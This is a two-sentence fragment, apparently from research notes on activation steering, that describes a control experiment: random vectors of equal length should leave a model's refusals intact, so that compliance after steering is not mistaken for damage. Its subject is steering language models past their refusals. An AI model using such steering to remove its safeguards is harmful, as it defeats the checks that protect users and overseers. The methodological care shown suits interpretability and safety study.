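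Random vectors of the same length should leave the refusals in place. Otherwise, compliance may only mean that the steering damaged the model.
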